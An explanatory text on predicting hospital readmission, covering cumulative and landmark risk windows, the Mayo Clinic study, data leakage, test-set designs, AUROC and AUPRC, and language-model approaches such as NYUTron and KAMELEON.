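On the day the woman with pneumonia goes home, her nurse may want to know how likely she is to be readmitted within 30 days. If she is still at home on day 8, the nurse may want to know how likely she is to be readmitted in the next week.

The 30-day figure is a cumulative risk, the chance of a return by day $t$. With death as a competing event, it is the $F_R(t)$ defined earlier. The day-8 figure is a landmark risk, the chance of a return in a later interval among patients who are alive and not yet readmitted when it begins. For an interval that starts after day $s$ and ends on day $t$, it is

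$$L(s,t) = \frac{F_R(t) - F_R(s)}{1 - F_R(s) - F_D(s)}$$

where $F_D(s)$ is the chance of having died by day $s$ without a readmission. The top of the fraction is the share of all patients who return during the interval. The bottom is the share who could still do so.

Of 617,841 Mayo Clinic discharges, 7.6% led to a return by day 7 and 11.1% by day 14. In the second week, 21,903 patients returned out of at most 570,947 still at risk when that week began, a landmark risk of at least 3.8%. Alkayali's group calculated 3.9% after removing patients who had died.

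Cumulative risk can only rise as the window gets longer, while landmark risk can fall. At Mayo, the landmark risk was 7.6% for days 0 to 7, 3.9% for days 8 to 14, 3.1% for days 15 to 21 and 3.0% for days 22 to 30. The last interval is a day longer than the first, so the daily risk fell more steeply than the interval risk, from about 0.95% to 0.33%.

### The Mayo Clinic study

Alkayali and colleagues wanted to know whether staff could use a score calculated at discharge to decide when to follow patients up, as well as whom. They used records from July 2017 to March 2024 and 277 candidate predictors, including earlier admissions, laboratory results, medicines and social circumstances. Their models were gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it.

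Patients returned within 30 days after 16.3% of discharges, and 68% of those returns came in the first 14 days. The AUROC was 0.812 for predicting a return within 7 days and 0.796 for a return within 30 days. Average predicted risks were close to the observed rates, at 7.4% versus 7.6% for 7 days and 16.5% versus 16.3% for 30 days.

The investigators then calculated what would happen if a hospital selected the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk. For each window, they report the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of selected patients who return, and the number needed to treat (NNT), which is the number of selected patients who must receive a programme to prevent one return.

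| Cumulative window | PPV | NNT | Landmark interval | PPV | NNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By day 7 | 58.5% | 8.6 | Days 0–7 | 58.3% | 8.6 |
| By day 14 | 64.6% | 7.7 | Days 8–14 | 16.0% | 31.3 |
| By day 21 | 69.8% | 7.2 | Days 15–21 | 14.5% | 34.6 |
| By day 30 | 74.3% | 6.7 | Days 22–30 | 12.9% | 38.6 |

The cumulative PPV rises because the 30-day figure still includes everyone who came back in the first week. By week four, most of the selected patients who were going to return have already done so. A manager who saw only the left half of the table might miss this and conclude that the score works best for a programme in that week.

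The NNT depends on the PPV and on the relative risk reduction (RRR), the proportion of returns that the programme prevents:

$$\text{NNT} = \frac{1}{\text{PPV} \times \text{RRR}}$$

Suppose a hospital selects 1,000 patients using a score with a PPV of 58.3%, so 583 would return without the programme. If the programme prevents 20% of those returns, about 117 fewer patients come back, and the hospital treats about 8.6 patients to prevent one return (the NNT). With a PPV of 16.0%, the same programme prevents 32 returns and the NNT is about 31.

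The 20% is an assumption that Alkayali's group took from a meta-analysis of outpatient follow-up and 30-day readmission, and they call their NNTs illustrative. They also applied it equally to every interval, although a clinic visit on day 7 cannot prevent a return on day 3. If a programme prevented only 5% of first-week returns, its NNT for that week would be 34, slightly worse than the 31 for the second week under the original assumption.

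Each landmark NNT also applies to a programme that acts in only one interval. If the same patients were at the top of the list in all three later intervals, each would have a chance of $1 - 0.840 \times 0.855 \times 0.871$, or about 37%, of returning between day 8 and day 30. A programme that supported them throughout would have an NNT of about 13. This is a best case, because the list would change somewhat from week to week. The estimate suggests that a discharge score can pick out patients likely to return after the first week, even though it is poor at predicting which week.

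Selecting more patients makes every figure worse. With the top 20% selected, the PPV falls from 23.2% in the first week to 7.6% in days 22 to 30, and the NNT rises from 21.6 to 66.2. Net benefit, which weighs correctly predicted readmissions against unnecessary flags, was also greatest in the first week.

For later follow-up, they suggest recalculating the risk after discharge. Their models didn't include events after the patient left, such as a missed appointment, and they think such events may matter more as the weeks pass.

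### Why the first week looks so predictable

A PPV of 58% for a single week is remarkably high. In the HOSPITAL score's nine-hospital test, 27% of flagged discharges led to a return within a month. Alkayali's group attribute the lower PPVs after the first week to the lower rate of returns, but that accounts for only about half of the drop. The selected 5% returned 7.7 times as often as the average patient in the first week, compared with 4.1 to 4.7 times as often in the later intervals.

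Part of the explanation may be how admissions were counted in the Mayo data. Alkayali and colleagues included transitional care and hospice admissions as well as ordinary inpatient stays. They found that discharge destination was among the strongest predictors, along with illness burden and earlier hospital use. Suppose a patient finishes her acute treatment and moves to a transitional care bed, and the record system logs the move as a discharge and a new admission. She would appear to have been readmitted within hours. A model that includes discharge destination could predict this readmission almost perfectly, but a phone call could not and should not prevent the move.

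Some of the published figures fit this explanation. In the first week, 10.2% of patients from small towns returned, compared with 6.9% of those from metropolitan areas. On days 8 to 30 the order reversed, with 7.5% of small-town patients and 9.1% of metropolitan patients returning. Transfers to a bed closer to home would produce this early excess. If small-town patients were simply sicker or had less care near home, their risk would probably have stayed higher after day 7. However, the excess is only about 2,400 returns, or 5% of the first-week total. It could not by itself explain the high PPV, although transfers among city patients could also contribute.

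The pattern of deaths is similarly suggestive. The records show a death for 10.1% of the patients who returned in the first week and 1.6% of those who returned on days 22 to 30. Moves into hospice care would produce such a gap, but patients who return early also have more of the month left during which they could die.

The investigators also repeated their analysis on MIMIC-IV, a public dataset, using 267,491 discharges from 2008 to 2019. They trained new models because the two datasets have different predictors, so this tested their method rather than the finished Mayo model. Readmission was harder to predict at 7 days (AUROC 0.746) than at 30 days (0.781), the reverse of the Mayo result.

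The gap between Mayo and MIMIC-IV is wider on the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), roughly the average PPV across all thresholds. At 7 days, AUPRC was 0.483 at Mayo and 0.193 on MIMIC-IV, but at 30 days the figures were much closer, 0.515 and 0.436. Mayo's richer set of predictors may explain some of its advantage, but it is less clear why they would help so much more in the first week.

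A hospital can check for this problem in its own data by merging each transfer with the stay it continues, leaving out hospice admissions and recalculating the first-week PPV. If a third of the returns counted among the selected patients were transfers or hospice admissions, a PPV of 58% would fall to 39%, and the NNT would rise from 8.6 to about 13.

### Using a score built for another window

Hospitals that already have a 30-day score may be able to use it for the first week too. Saleh and colleagues tested this on 32,922 patients in Texas, of whom 4.4% returned within 7 days and 12.7% within 30. Their 30-day model had an AUROC of 0.69 for 30-day returns and 0.66 for 7-day returns. When they recalculated the weight of each predictor for 7-day returns, the AUROC stayed at 0.66 and the model was no better at sorting patients into high and low risk.

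The new weights did improve the probabilities, especially for the fifth of patients at highest risk. A model fitted to 30-day readmission, which happens to 12.7% of patients, will overstate the risk of 7-day readmission, which happens to 4.4%. A nurse who calls the twenty highest-scoring patients could therefore keep the 30-day score for the time being, but a manager who needs a 7-day probability should refit the model.

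The weights changed in the direction that Graham's 2015 study would suggest. Low sodium at discharge raised the odds of a 30-day return by 34% and of a 7-day return by 49%, while Medicaid insurance raised them by 55% and 37%. These shifts are tentative, because only 1,447 patients returned within 7 days and only 15 of the 24 predictors were still statistically significant in the 7-day model. Saleh's group expect further gains from new information about the day of discharge, such as whether staff had arranged timely follow-up and dispensed the patient's medicines.

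*Development and validation of dual-time-window readmission prediction models* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15-day and 30-day windows using 57,677 stays at one large hospital in China. The 15-day model had an AUROC of 0.840 and the 30-day model 0.820. The readmission rate was 9.47% within 15 days and 10.92% within 30 days, so 87% of the patients who returned within 30 days had done so by day 15.

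The patients who returned within 15 days had a median index stay of 91 days, compared with 20 days for the rest. Many of them were probably long-stay patients whom the hospital discharged and soon readmitted to continue the same treatment. The study counted planned returns too, because its data did not distinguish them from unplanned ones. Length of stay was one of the predictors, so a model could easily identify such patients. The high AUROC may therefore not carry over to a hospital where most returns are emergencies.

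Longer windows have not produced consistently better or worse results. *Externally Validated Machine Learning Models for 30-/90-/180-Day Unplanned Readmission* (Lee, Asghar and colleagues, 2026) predicted readmissions among American patients with head and neck cancer. The AUROC rose from 0.725 at 30 days to 0.746 at 90 and 0.756 at 180. But their database does not link a patient's records from one calendar year to the next, so the 30-day analysis covered only discharges from January to November, the 90-day analysis January to September, and the 180-day analysis January to June.

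This produced a 180-day readmission rate of 22.3%, lower than the 90-day rate of 22.6%, which would be impossible in a single group of patients. The month of discharge was also one of the strongest predictors. When Lee's group removed it, the AUROCs at 30, 90 and 180 days were 0.719, 0.733 and 0.735, so the gain from 30 to 180 days halved.

Al Wahaibi, Al Jaadi and colleagues (2026) studied 881 general medicine patients in Oman for *Machine Learning Prediction of 90-Day Readmission and Mortality in General Internal Medicine*. Within 90 days, 33.4% had returned, counting emergency department visits. The best AUROC for predicting these returns was 0.645, and adding information from the hospital stay to what doctors knew at admission did not improve it. The same data predicted death within 90 days much better, with an AUROC of about 0.82, although only 42 patients died.

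Their data also show how easily staff can misapply a time window when recording readmissions. When the investigators recalculated every interval from the dates, they corrected the 90-day readmission label for 38 of 935 patients. Staff had marked 23 of them as readmitted within 90 days although they came back later, and had missed 15 who did come back within 90 days.

### Why scores from different windows cannot be compared directly

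| Data | Window in days | Readmission rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alkayali and colleagues, Mayo Clinic | 7 / 30 | 7.6% / 16.3% | 0.812 / 0.796 |
| Alkayali and colleagues, MIMIC-IV | 7 / 30 | 5.6% / 15.3% | 0.746 / 0.781 |
| Saleh and colleagues | 7 / 30 | 4.4% / 12.7% | 0.66 / 0.69 |
| Guan and colleagues | 15 / 30 | 9.5% / 10.9% | 0.840 / 0.820 |
| Lee and colleagues | 30 / 90 / 180 | 15.4% / 22.6% / 22.3% | 0.725 / 0.746 / 0.756 |
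| Al Wahaibi and colleagues | 90 | 33.4% | 0.645 |

The shorter window has the higher AUROC in two of these datasets and the lower one in three. Even within one dataset, the two AUROCs measure different things. A patient who returns on day 12 counts as not readmitted in a 7-day test, so the model should rank her low, but as readmitted in a 30-day test, so it should rank her high. Between datasets, the patients and the definition of a return also differ. The table therefore cannot show that Guan's 15-day model is better than Saleh's 7-day one.

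Measures of overall error are even more misleading. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened, with a return counted as 1 and no return as 0, so lower is better. Rare events produce low Brier scores automatically, so the Mayo model's scores of 0.051 for 7 days and 0.107 for 30 days exaggerate how much better its 7-day predictions were. If a fraction $p$ of patients return, a model that gives every patient that average risk scores $p(1-p)$, which is 0.070 for 7 days and 0.136 for 30 days. Compared with that baseline, the Mayo model cut the error by 27% at 7 days and 22% at 30 days.

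The model's 7-day Brier score on MIMIC-IV was 0.049, slightly better than at Mayo. But predicting the average readmission rate for every patient in MIMIC-IV would have scored 0.053, so the model cut the error by only 7%.

Individual risks don't convert from one window to another by simple arithmetic either. Seven days is 23% of 30 days, but 23% of Mayo's 30-day readmission rate is 3.8%, half the actual 7-day rate. A hospital also can't keep the same threshold when it changes the window. A threshold of 20% is just above Mayo's average 30-day risk but more than two and a half times its average 7-day risk, so it would flag far fewer patients with the 7-day window.

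Separate models for each window can give contradictory predictions. Gao's group trained one model for 30 days and another for 90, so a patient could get a higher predicted risk for 30 days than for 90. A model that estimates the risk for each successive day or interval and adds up the results, as in the formula for $F_R(t)$, avoids this because the total can't fall as the window gets longer.

### Matching the window to the purpose

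| Purpose | Window | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare patients before discharge and support them in the first days | 7 days, cumulative | Transfers that look like returns; few events for training |
| Plan calls and visits in weeks two to four | Days 8 to 30, landmark | Recalculate the risk after the first week, with new information |
| Estimate exposure to the Medicare penalty | 30 days, cumulative | Use CMS's definition and include returns to other hospitals |
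| Run a chronic disease programme or offer a 90-day surgical warranty | 90 days, cumulative | More unrelated returns; show the risk of death separately |
| Compare the quality of inpatient care between hospitals | 7 days or fewer | Failings that all hospitals share do not show up |
| Choose between two scores | The same window for both | Use the same patients and the same definition of a return |

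A single programme may need more than one of these windows. In TARGET-READ, the Swiss trial, support ran from a teaching session before discharge to a second phone call on day 14. If Swiss patients returned at the same pace as Mayo's, about two-thirds of the month's returns would have happened by the end of day 14, so the second call could affect only the remaining third. A hospital that copied the programme could use a 7-day score to choose patients for the teaching and the first call. On day 14 it could recalculate the risk for everyone still at home and call those now at highest risk, including some whom the score had not flagged at discharge.

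## Testing how well a model ranks patients

Before testing a readmission model, a hospital has to decide whether staff will use it at admission, on each day of the stay or at discharge, because that determines which facts the model may use. On the day the woman with pneumonia arrives, a score could use her age, her two earlier stays and her first blood tests. By day three it could add new results and the ward notes written so far. At discharge it could add the length of her stay (six days), her last haemoglobin and where she is going. The diagnosis codes for this stay would still be missing, and LACE is hard to use on the ward for the same reason.

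A later prediction uses more information but leaves staff less time to act on it. Grossman Liu, Rogers and colleagues (2021) appraised 81 models in *Published models that predict hospital readmission* and found that only 39 took account of changes in the patient's condition while in hospital.

### Information from the future

Researchers usually test models on old records, which also contain facts that nobody knew at the moment of prediction. If the model uses such facts, a problem called leakage, it will look better in the test than it will be on the ward.

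Billing codes are a common source of data leakage. According to Ramadan and Liu (2025), 40.2% of published models for predicting an outcome within the same hospital stay used diagnosis codes as inputs. Their own models, trained on such codes, predicted deaths in hospital very accurately. The codes for brain death and palliative care were among the most important, but they are recorded too late to help predict a death.

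Codes from the index admission do not reveal a readmission in the same way, since it has not happened yet, but a nurse still can't use them on the day of discharge. *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (Najafi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents its model as a tool for the point of discharge. Yet the inputs, which come from one Boston hospital, include the first ten diagnosis codes of the stay. Removing any single group of code-based inputs lowered the AUROC by 0.005 at most, so the codes probably improved it only slightly. However, the groups overlap, and removing all of them at once could lower it more.

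One remedy is to use only codes from earlier stays. Another is to use a present-on-admission flag, which marks diagnoses the patient already had on arrival. MIMIC-IV has no such flag, so *LeakBench* (2026), an audit of AI agents that build clinical models, uses timing instead. For a prediction 24 hours after admission, it allows the earliest laboratory values up to that hour but treats length of stay, procedures and laboratory results from the whole stay as leaks.

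Length of stay is a valid input for a score calculated at discharge, such as the HOSPITAL score, but using it any earlier leaks future information into the prediction. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (Uddin and colleagues, 2026) reports this mistake in an earlier version of its own model, which predicted death in intensive care from the first 48 hours of data but also used the total length of stay. Longer stays were associated with death, so this input gave the model information about the outcome that would not be available at 48 hours. The team removed it and replaced all their earlier results.

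Time stamps can mislead too. Suppose a doctor finishes a discharge summary four days late and mentions that the patient has since been back to the emergency department. If the database files the summary under the date of discharge, the model's inputs will include the outcome it is meant to predict. Researchers should therefore filter notes by the time a doctor signed them. Even that may not be enough, as *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) points out for models that predict when a patient will go home. Progress notes often mention discharge plans in advance, so the inputs can include decisions that staff have already made.

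Blood tests raise the same problem on a scale of hours. A nurse may take a sample at 8 a.m. and get the result at 2 p.m., so a model that runs at noon must not use the value. In *Curiosity-0826-4B*, Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026) record the sample when it is collected and the value when the result arrives.

Information can leak from the training data to the test data if the same patient appears in both, so the Mayo Clinic group never used any patient to both train and test a model. For example, if a woman has four admissions in the training data and two in the test data, the model can learn that her unusual combination of medicines goes with frequent returns. Najafi's group also kept all of a patient's admissions in the same set. Its data contained 422,622 admissions from 176,901 patients, an average of 2.4 each.

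### Four ways to build a test set

| Test set | How researchers build it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Set aside a random share of admissions | Patients who appear on both sides; changes over time; other hospitals |
| Patient-level | Set aside a random share of patients | Changes over time; other hospitals |
| Temporal | Train on earlier dates and test on later ones | Other hospitals |
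| External | Run the finished model on patients from another hospital | Later changes at that hospital |

The choice of test data can change the result more than the choice of model does. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested NYUTron, a language model trained on doctors' notes at NYU Langone Health in New York. Its AUROC for 30-day readmission was 0.841 on a random test set, 0.802 on discharge notes from the seven months after the training period, and 0.787 in live use the following year.

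Part of the first drop may have occurred because the text on which the group first trained NYUTron included most of the notes in the random test set (without the outcomes) but none of the later notes. A simpler model with the four LACE items also did worse on the later patients, but the language models seemed more sensitive to the change.

Patients in a temporal test must be followed for the model's full prediction window. *Dynamic evolution of readmission risk factors*, a 2026 study of type 2 diabetes, set aside patients from 2024 as a later test set. They could be used to test the 30-day and 60-day models, but not the 365-day model, because they did not yet have a full year of follow-up.

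AUROC usually drops most in external tests. *TWICE* (2026) reports that its intensive care model had an average AUROC of 0.830 over 17 prediction tasks on its home data, but 0.737 and 0.763 on two outside databases. The strongest conventional model fell from 0.829 to 0.741 and 0.734. Since both models fell by similar amounts, the drop probably comes mostly from differences between hospitals and their records. A hospital that buys a model with a published AUROC of 0.80 could plausibly measure 0.72 on its own patients.

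Retraining a model on local patients often recovers some of the loss, but the retrained model is a new model and needs its own test. For example, Jiang's group used 42,180 discharge notes from Boston to adapt NYUTron to intensive care patients there, and the adapted model reached an AUROC of 0.670. This shows that hospitals can adapt the model, but not how well the New York version would have ranked Boston patients without retraining.

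### What the AUROC measures

Suppose a model gives five patients risks of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and the patients at 40% and 10% return. There are six ways to pair a patient who returned with one who did not. The 40% patient ranks above all three of the others, and the 10% patient ranks above one. The model gets four of the six pairs right, so the AUROC is 0.67. In general,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0} \sum_{i=1}^{n_1} \sum_{j=1}^{n_0} \left[ \mathbf{1}(s_i > s_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(s_i = s_j) \right]$$

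Here $s_i$ is the score of a patient who returned, $s_j$ is the score of one who did not, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of patients who did and did not return. The bracket is 1 when the returning patient has the higher score, 1/2 for a tie and 0 otherwise.

As staff lower the threshold, they flag a larger share of the patients who will return (the true positive rate) but also a larger share of those who will not (the false positive rate). The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate.

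The AUROC weights every pair equally, including pairs of low-risk patients whom no nurse would call at any threshold, so it depends heavily on who is in the test. Including many healthy people who had minor planned operations adds easy pairs, which raise the AUROC without helping the ward team choose among its sick patients. NYUTron had an AUROC of 0.90 among neurology patients but only 0.68 among internal medicine patients without cancer, the group to which the woman with pneumonia would probably belong.

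### Why precision-recall depends on the readmission rate

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) focuses on the flagged patients instead. Precision is another name for the PPV, and recall is the share of returning patients whom the score flags. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold.

In the five-patient example, the first patient on the list returned, so precision there is 1. The other patient who returned is fourth, so two of the top four returned and precision there is 0.5. Averaging the two precisions, a common way to estimate the AUPRC, gives 0.75.

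Suppose we replace each of the three patients who stayed home with ten patients who have the same score. The readmission rate falls from 40% to 6%, since 2 of 32 patients now return. The AUROC is still 0.67, because the model still ranks two-thirds of the pairs correctly. But the readmitted patient with a 10% score is now 22nd on the list, where precision is 2 in 22, so the AUPRC falls to about 0.55.

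The same thing happens at any single threshold. If $p$ is the share of patients who return,

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Take a score that flags 79% of the patients who return and 20% of those who do not. Where 20% of patients return, half of the flags are correct. Where 4% return, only 14% are.

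A model that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the readmission rate, but its AUPRC roughly equals that rate. An AUPRC of 0.20 is therefore no better than guessing if 20% of patients return, but quite good if 4% do. Najafi's best model had an AUPRC of 0.441 when 20.1% of patients returned, about 2.2 times what guessing would achieve. Dividing AUPRC by the readmission rate makes hospitals easier to compare, but not fully comparable, because a perfect model's AUPRC of 1 is five times the rate when 20% return and 25 times the rate when 4% do.

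Researchers should also publish the margin of error, which depends mainly on how many patients were readmitted. The diabetes study's best 30-day model had an AUROC of 0.752, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.681 to 0.816. Its AUPRC was 0.166, with an interval from 0.096 to 0.283, so the highest plausible value is almost three times the lowest.

### From point scores to models trained on whole records

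Point scores such as LACE and HOSPITAL came from regression, which gives each risk factor a fixed weight. According to Al Wahaibi and colleagues, both typically reach an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.68 when other hospitals test them. Machine-learning models can use thousands of inputs and let the effect of one depend on another.

In *Assessment of Machine Learning vs Standard Prediction Rules for Predicting Hospital Readmissions*, Morgan, Bame and colleagues (2019) tested a machine-learning score on 16,649 discharges from three hospitals and found that it ranked patients significantly better than the usual scores. But the machine-learning score was tailored to those hospitals and the usual scores came from elsewhere, so some of the improvement may be due to local fitting.

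Najafi and colleagues compared six methods more fairly by running them on the same 85,040 test admissions with the same outcome. With their main set of inputs, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.705, a neural network 0.732 and gradient-boosted trees 0.741, about 0.04 above regression. Using only administrative and personal details, such as length of stay, insurance and discharge destination, gave an AUROC of 0.699, and adding thousands of inputs on diagnoses, medicines and blood tests raised it by only about 0.04.

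The group was mainly interested in grouping raw codes by medical meaning, so that related diseases share an input. It reports a gain of 0.028 from this grouping for its best boosted-tree model, but its published AUROCs are 0.741 with the grouping and 0.736 with a language model's representation of the codes, a difference of only 0.005.

Language models can take doctors' notes as input, which may include details missing from the coded record, such as how well a patient manages at home. NYUTron's developers trained a language model directly on the outcome. *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction* (2026) describes a system that turns each note into 32 numbers and passes them, with the coded data, to a boosted-tree model. The system's developers avoid asking a language model for the risk directly because they expect poorly calibrated probabilities and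 errors with negated phrases such as "no chest pain".

*REACT-LLM* (2025) gives a language model a patient's diagnoses, procedures, medicines and results from the first 24 hours in intensive care, then asks it directly for the probability of readmission as a number between 0 and 1. This method needs no training data, so a hospital could try it in a day.

Other developers train models on the coded record itself. They turn each patient's history into a sequence of events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and admissions, and the model learns to predict the next event and often its timing. *One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026) compares six such models with boosted trees on records from a large urban medical centre. For readmission, the boosted trees had an AUROC of 0.732 and the six models scored between 0.749 and 0.784. The gain was larger for predicting death, where the boosted trees scored 0.875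 and the best record-trained models 0.963.

Epic's model Curiosity-0826-4B was trained on records from a database of more than 300 million patients. Given a patient's history, it generates many possible continuations, and staff could estimate her risk of readmission as the share in which she returns to hospital within 30 days. It needs no separate training to predict readmission. Nagarathnam and colleagues report that it generally matched or beat its predecessor on tasks both can do. They call for further tests in new settings and among different groups of patients.

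### NYUTron

To build NYUTron, Jiang's group first trained a fairly small language model, with 109 million parameters, to fill in missing words in 7.25 million clinical notes from 387,144 patients. They then trained it to predict readmission, using about 507,000 discharge notes labelled with whether the patient came back within 30 days.

On later patients, NYUTron's AUROC was about 0.05 higher than that of a boosted-tree model using the four LACE items, but the two models did about equally well when they had only 100 or 1,000 labelled examples.

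In a small comparison with doctors, six physicians and NYUTron each judged 20 discharge summaries, 11 from patients who were readmitted and 9 from patients who were not. NYUTron identified 9 of the 11 readmitted patients and the median physician identified half, while each wrongly flagged one of the other nine. The difference was only three or four patients, and more than half of the patients in the test were readmitted, compared with 11% in ordinary practice. The cases also came from the random test set, on which NYUTron did best. Doctors on the ward would know more than the summary contains, although the earlier research on doctors and nurses suggests that this may not help them much.

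A more informative test ran from January to April 2022, when NYUTron scored discharge notes as doctors signed them. Staff did not act on the scores. Of 29,286 discharges, 3,271 were followed by readmission within 30 days, and the model flagged 2,692 of these, or 82%. But its PPV was only 20.6%, so it must have flagged about 13,100 discharges, or 45% of the total. Few hospitals could offer a transitional care programme to almost half of their patients.

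Six physicians then reviewed 100 of the readmissions that NYUTron had predicted correctly. They judged that 61 were unplanned and 27 were preventable. If those cases were typical, the 13,100 flags included about 730 preventable readmissions, or one in 18.

The average predicted risk was 82% for planned returns and 32% for unplanned ones. Planned returns are probably easy to predict, because the discharge note may well mention the next treatment. The label counted both kinds, so the AUROC of 0.787 partly reflects how well the model predicts returns that nobody wants to prevent. Its AUROC for unplanned returns alone would probably be lower.

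NYU Langone Health's *Creating Foundational AI Models for the Health System* describes the tool as in use in its hospitals. Jiang's group wrote that the real proof would have to come from randomised trials of care based on the predictions. Some of the same researchers later studied where such models work. In *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied a language model trained only on clinical notes and compared its readmission predictions across four hospitals and across patients with different insurance, ages and levels of illness.

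### KAMELEON

KAMELEON has the highest AUROC for readmission among these language-model studies. Datta, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Model for Multimodal Electronic Health Record–Based Risk Prediction*. They used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care patients from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV.

In KAMELEON, a language model receives a summary of the patient's notes, a few similar patients and related medical knowledge, and writes a prediction with its reasons. Software turns that text into numbers and combines them with vital signs, personal details and billing codes. A balanced random forest then makes the final prediction. It is a large set of decision trees, each trained on equal numbers of patients who were and were not readmitted.

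KAMELEON had an AUROC of 0.845 on a test set of 2,425 stays, of which 3.8%, about 92, led to a readmission. It flagged about 73 of these 92 stays, along with about 470 that did not lead to a readmission. Because there were so few readmissions, the AUROC has a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.05.

The comparison between KAMELEON and other models is hard to interpret because the models were probably not all tested on the same patients. A model's PPV, true positive rate and false positive rate together determine the readmission rate in its test set. The published figures imply a rate of about 4% for KAMELEON's best version, about 13% for several of the simpler models and about 20% for the general language models.

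Differences in readmission rate matter most for the AUPRC, because random guessing scores about the readmission rate. Datta and colleagues note as an exception that a medical language model, LLaMA3-Med42, beat KAMELEON on this measure, 0.210 to 0.150. But if 20% of the patients in LLaMA3-Med42's test were readmitted, its score was about the same as guessing, while KAMELEON's was about four times as high as guessing on its own test.

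The test also gave a poor measure of the general language models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model from 2025, had an AUROC of 0.498, and a medical version of Google's Gemma had 0.480. Those figures match the average of each model's true positive rate and its specificity (the share of non-returning patients it left unflagged), which is the AUROC of a model that answers only yes or no. The test therefore did not measure how well either model could rank patients by probability. Claude answered yes for more than 90% of patients. Much stronger general models have appeared since, and a fair test would ask them for a probability and give them the coded data as well as the notes.

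Two comparisons seem to use similar patients. A balanced random forest without the language model scored 0.673, and KAMELEON without the written reasons scored 0.699. The text therefore seems to add about 0.15, far more than notes or codes usually add. This is surprising because the language model's own predictions were close to chance (0.506), though apparently on a different sample.

Anyone who reuses KAMELEON should check how it selects similar patients. The paper describes sorting them by "matching or nonmatching ground truth labels". If this means comparing their outcomes with that of the patient being predicted, the prompt would reveal that patient's outcome. There is no leak if the labels only separate similar patients who were readmitted from those who were not. The billing codes among the inputs are another concern, and the method has had no external test.

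### Why published AUROCs do not rank the methods

| Study | Patients | Returned | Main inputs | Test set | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathys and colleagues | Four Swiss hospitals | 13.2%, including deaths | HOSPITAL score | External | 0.66 |
| Najafi and colleagues | Adults at one Boston hospital | 20.1% | Codes, blood tests, medicines, personal details | Patient-level | 0.741 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Acute care in New York | 11.2% | Discharge notes | Live use | 0.787 |
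| Datta and colleagues | Intensive care, same Boston hospital | 3.8% | Notes, vital signs, codes | Patient-level | 0.845 |

No two rows of this table share the same patients, outcome, inputs and kind of test, so the AUROC gap of almost 0.2 does not show that a language model improves on the HOSPITAL score by that much. The simplest score was tested on patients from hospitals that had no part in building it, which is the hardest test in the table. The model with the highest AUROC had an easier test, at the one hospital that supplied its training data.

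Tests on the same database can have very different readmission rates. *HERMES* (2026) also uses MIMIC-III, but 18.1% of the patients in its validation set returned within 30 days, more than four times KAMELEON's rate. It uses the first 48 hours of each intensive care stay, and the two teams evidently selected patients or defined readmission differently. Among MIMIC-IV patients, the rate was 20.1% in Najafi's study, 15.3% in the Mayo Clinic study and 24.4% in the *HERMES* validation set.

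Ranking methods requires comparing them on the same patients. In such comparisons, boosted trees beat regression by about 0.04 in Najafi's data, and the best record-trained models beat boosted trees by about 0.05 in another hospital's data. These gains are useful but smaller than the differences that changing the test can produce.

Systematic reviews collect many such results. *Predicting Early Unplanned Readmission to Critical Care Units Using Machine Learning*, a 2026 study, reports a median AUROC of 0.68 for machine-learning readmission models. For patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, *AI/ML driven prediction of COPD exacerbations and readmissions* combined four studies and found an AUROC of 0.73. For patients who had a blocked heart artery widened, *Risk Prediction Models for Hospital Readmission After Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* found AUROCs from 0.660 to 0.899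 and a combined estimate of 0.80, but rated every study at high risk of bias.

The outcome being predicted seems to partly limit how well a model can rank patients. Even with data from more than 400 intensive care units, earlier researchers predicted early readmission with an AUROC of only 0.71, compared with 0.92 for death after discharge, according to the critical care study. Whether a patient returns also depends on things that records rarely capture, such as whether she has help at home and can get an appointment.

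Reviews can also miss weak models. *Predicting 30-Day Readmission After Stroke* found 20 studies with 358,434 patients, but five of the studies gave no AUROC or similar figure the reviewers could use.

Hospitals rarely have good external evidence for the model they are considering, and Najafi's and Datta's models have none. Even sound internal testing is uncommon. Only four of the 81 models that Grossman Liu's group appraised had undergone cross-validation or a similarly rigorous internal test. In cross-validation, researchers divide the data into several parts and test the model on each part after training it on the others. When the group asked developers whether any institution was using their model, seven of the 14 who replied said yes.

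### A checklist for reading a study

Grossman Liu and colleagues developed 15 recommendations for readmission models using the Delphi method, which collects expert opinion over several rounds. In the first round, 54 people who had built or used such models answered a survey. Only five answered the second, so the list depends heavily on the researchers' own revisions. The 81 models met 6.8 of the 15 recommendations on average, and none met them all. The models date from 1985 to 2015 and 95% used regression, so these results provide little evidence about recent machine learning.

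The table combines the recommendations about ranking with checks for the leaks and test designs described above. It partly overlaps with TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline for prediction models, which recommends that researchers state how they used their data for training and testing, and how the two sets of patients differ.

| Question to ask | Models that did this, out of 81 |
|---|---|
| Does the study state the model's purpose and which patients it covers? | 44 |
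| Can the hospital's computers supply the inputs, without manual entry? | 55 |
| Does the model use recent changes in the patient's condition? | 39 |
| Does the outcome leave out planned or unavoidable returns? | 42 |
| Does the outcome include returns to other hospitals? | 6 |
| Does the study report missing data, and can the model handle it? | 13 |
| Did the researchers use cross-validation or a similarly rigorous internal test? | 4 |
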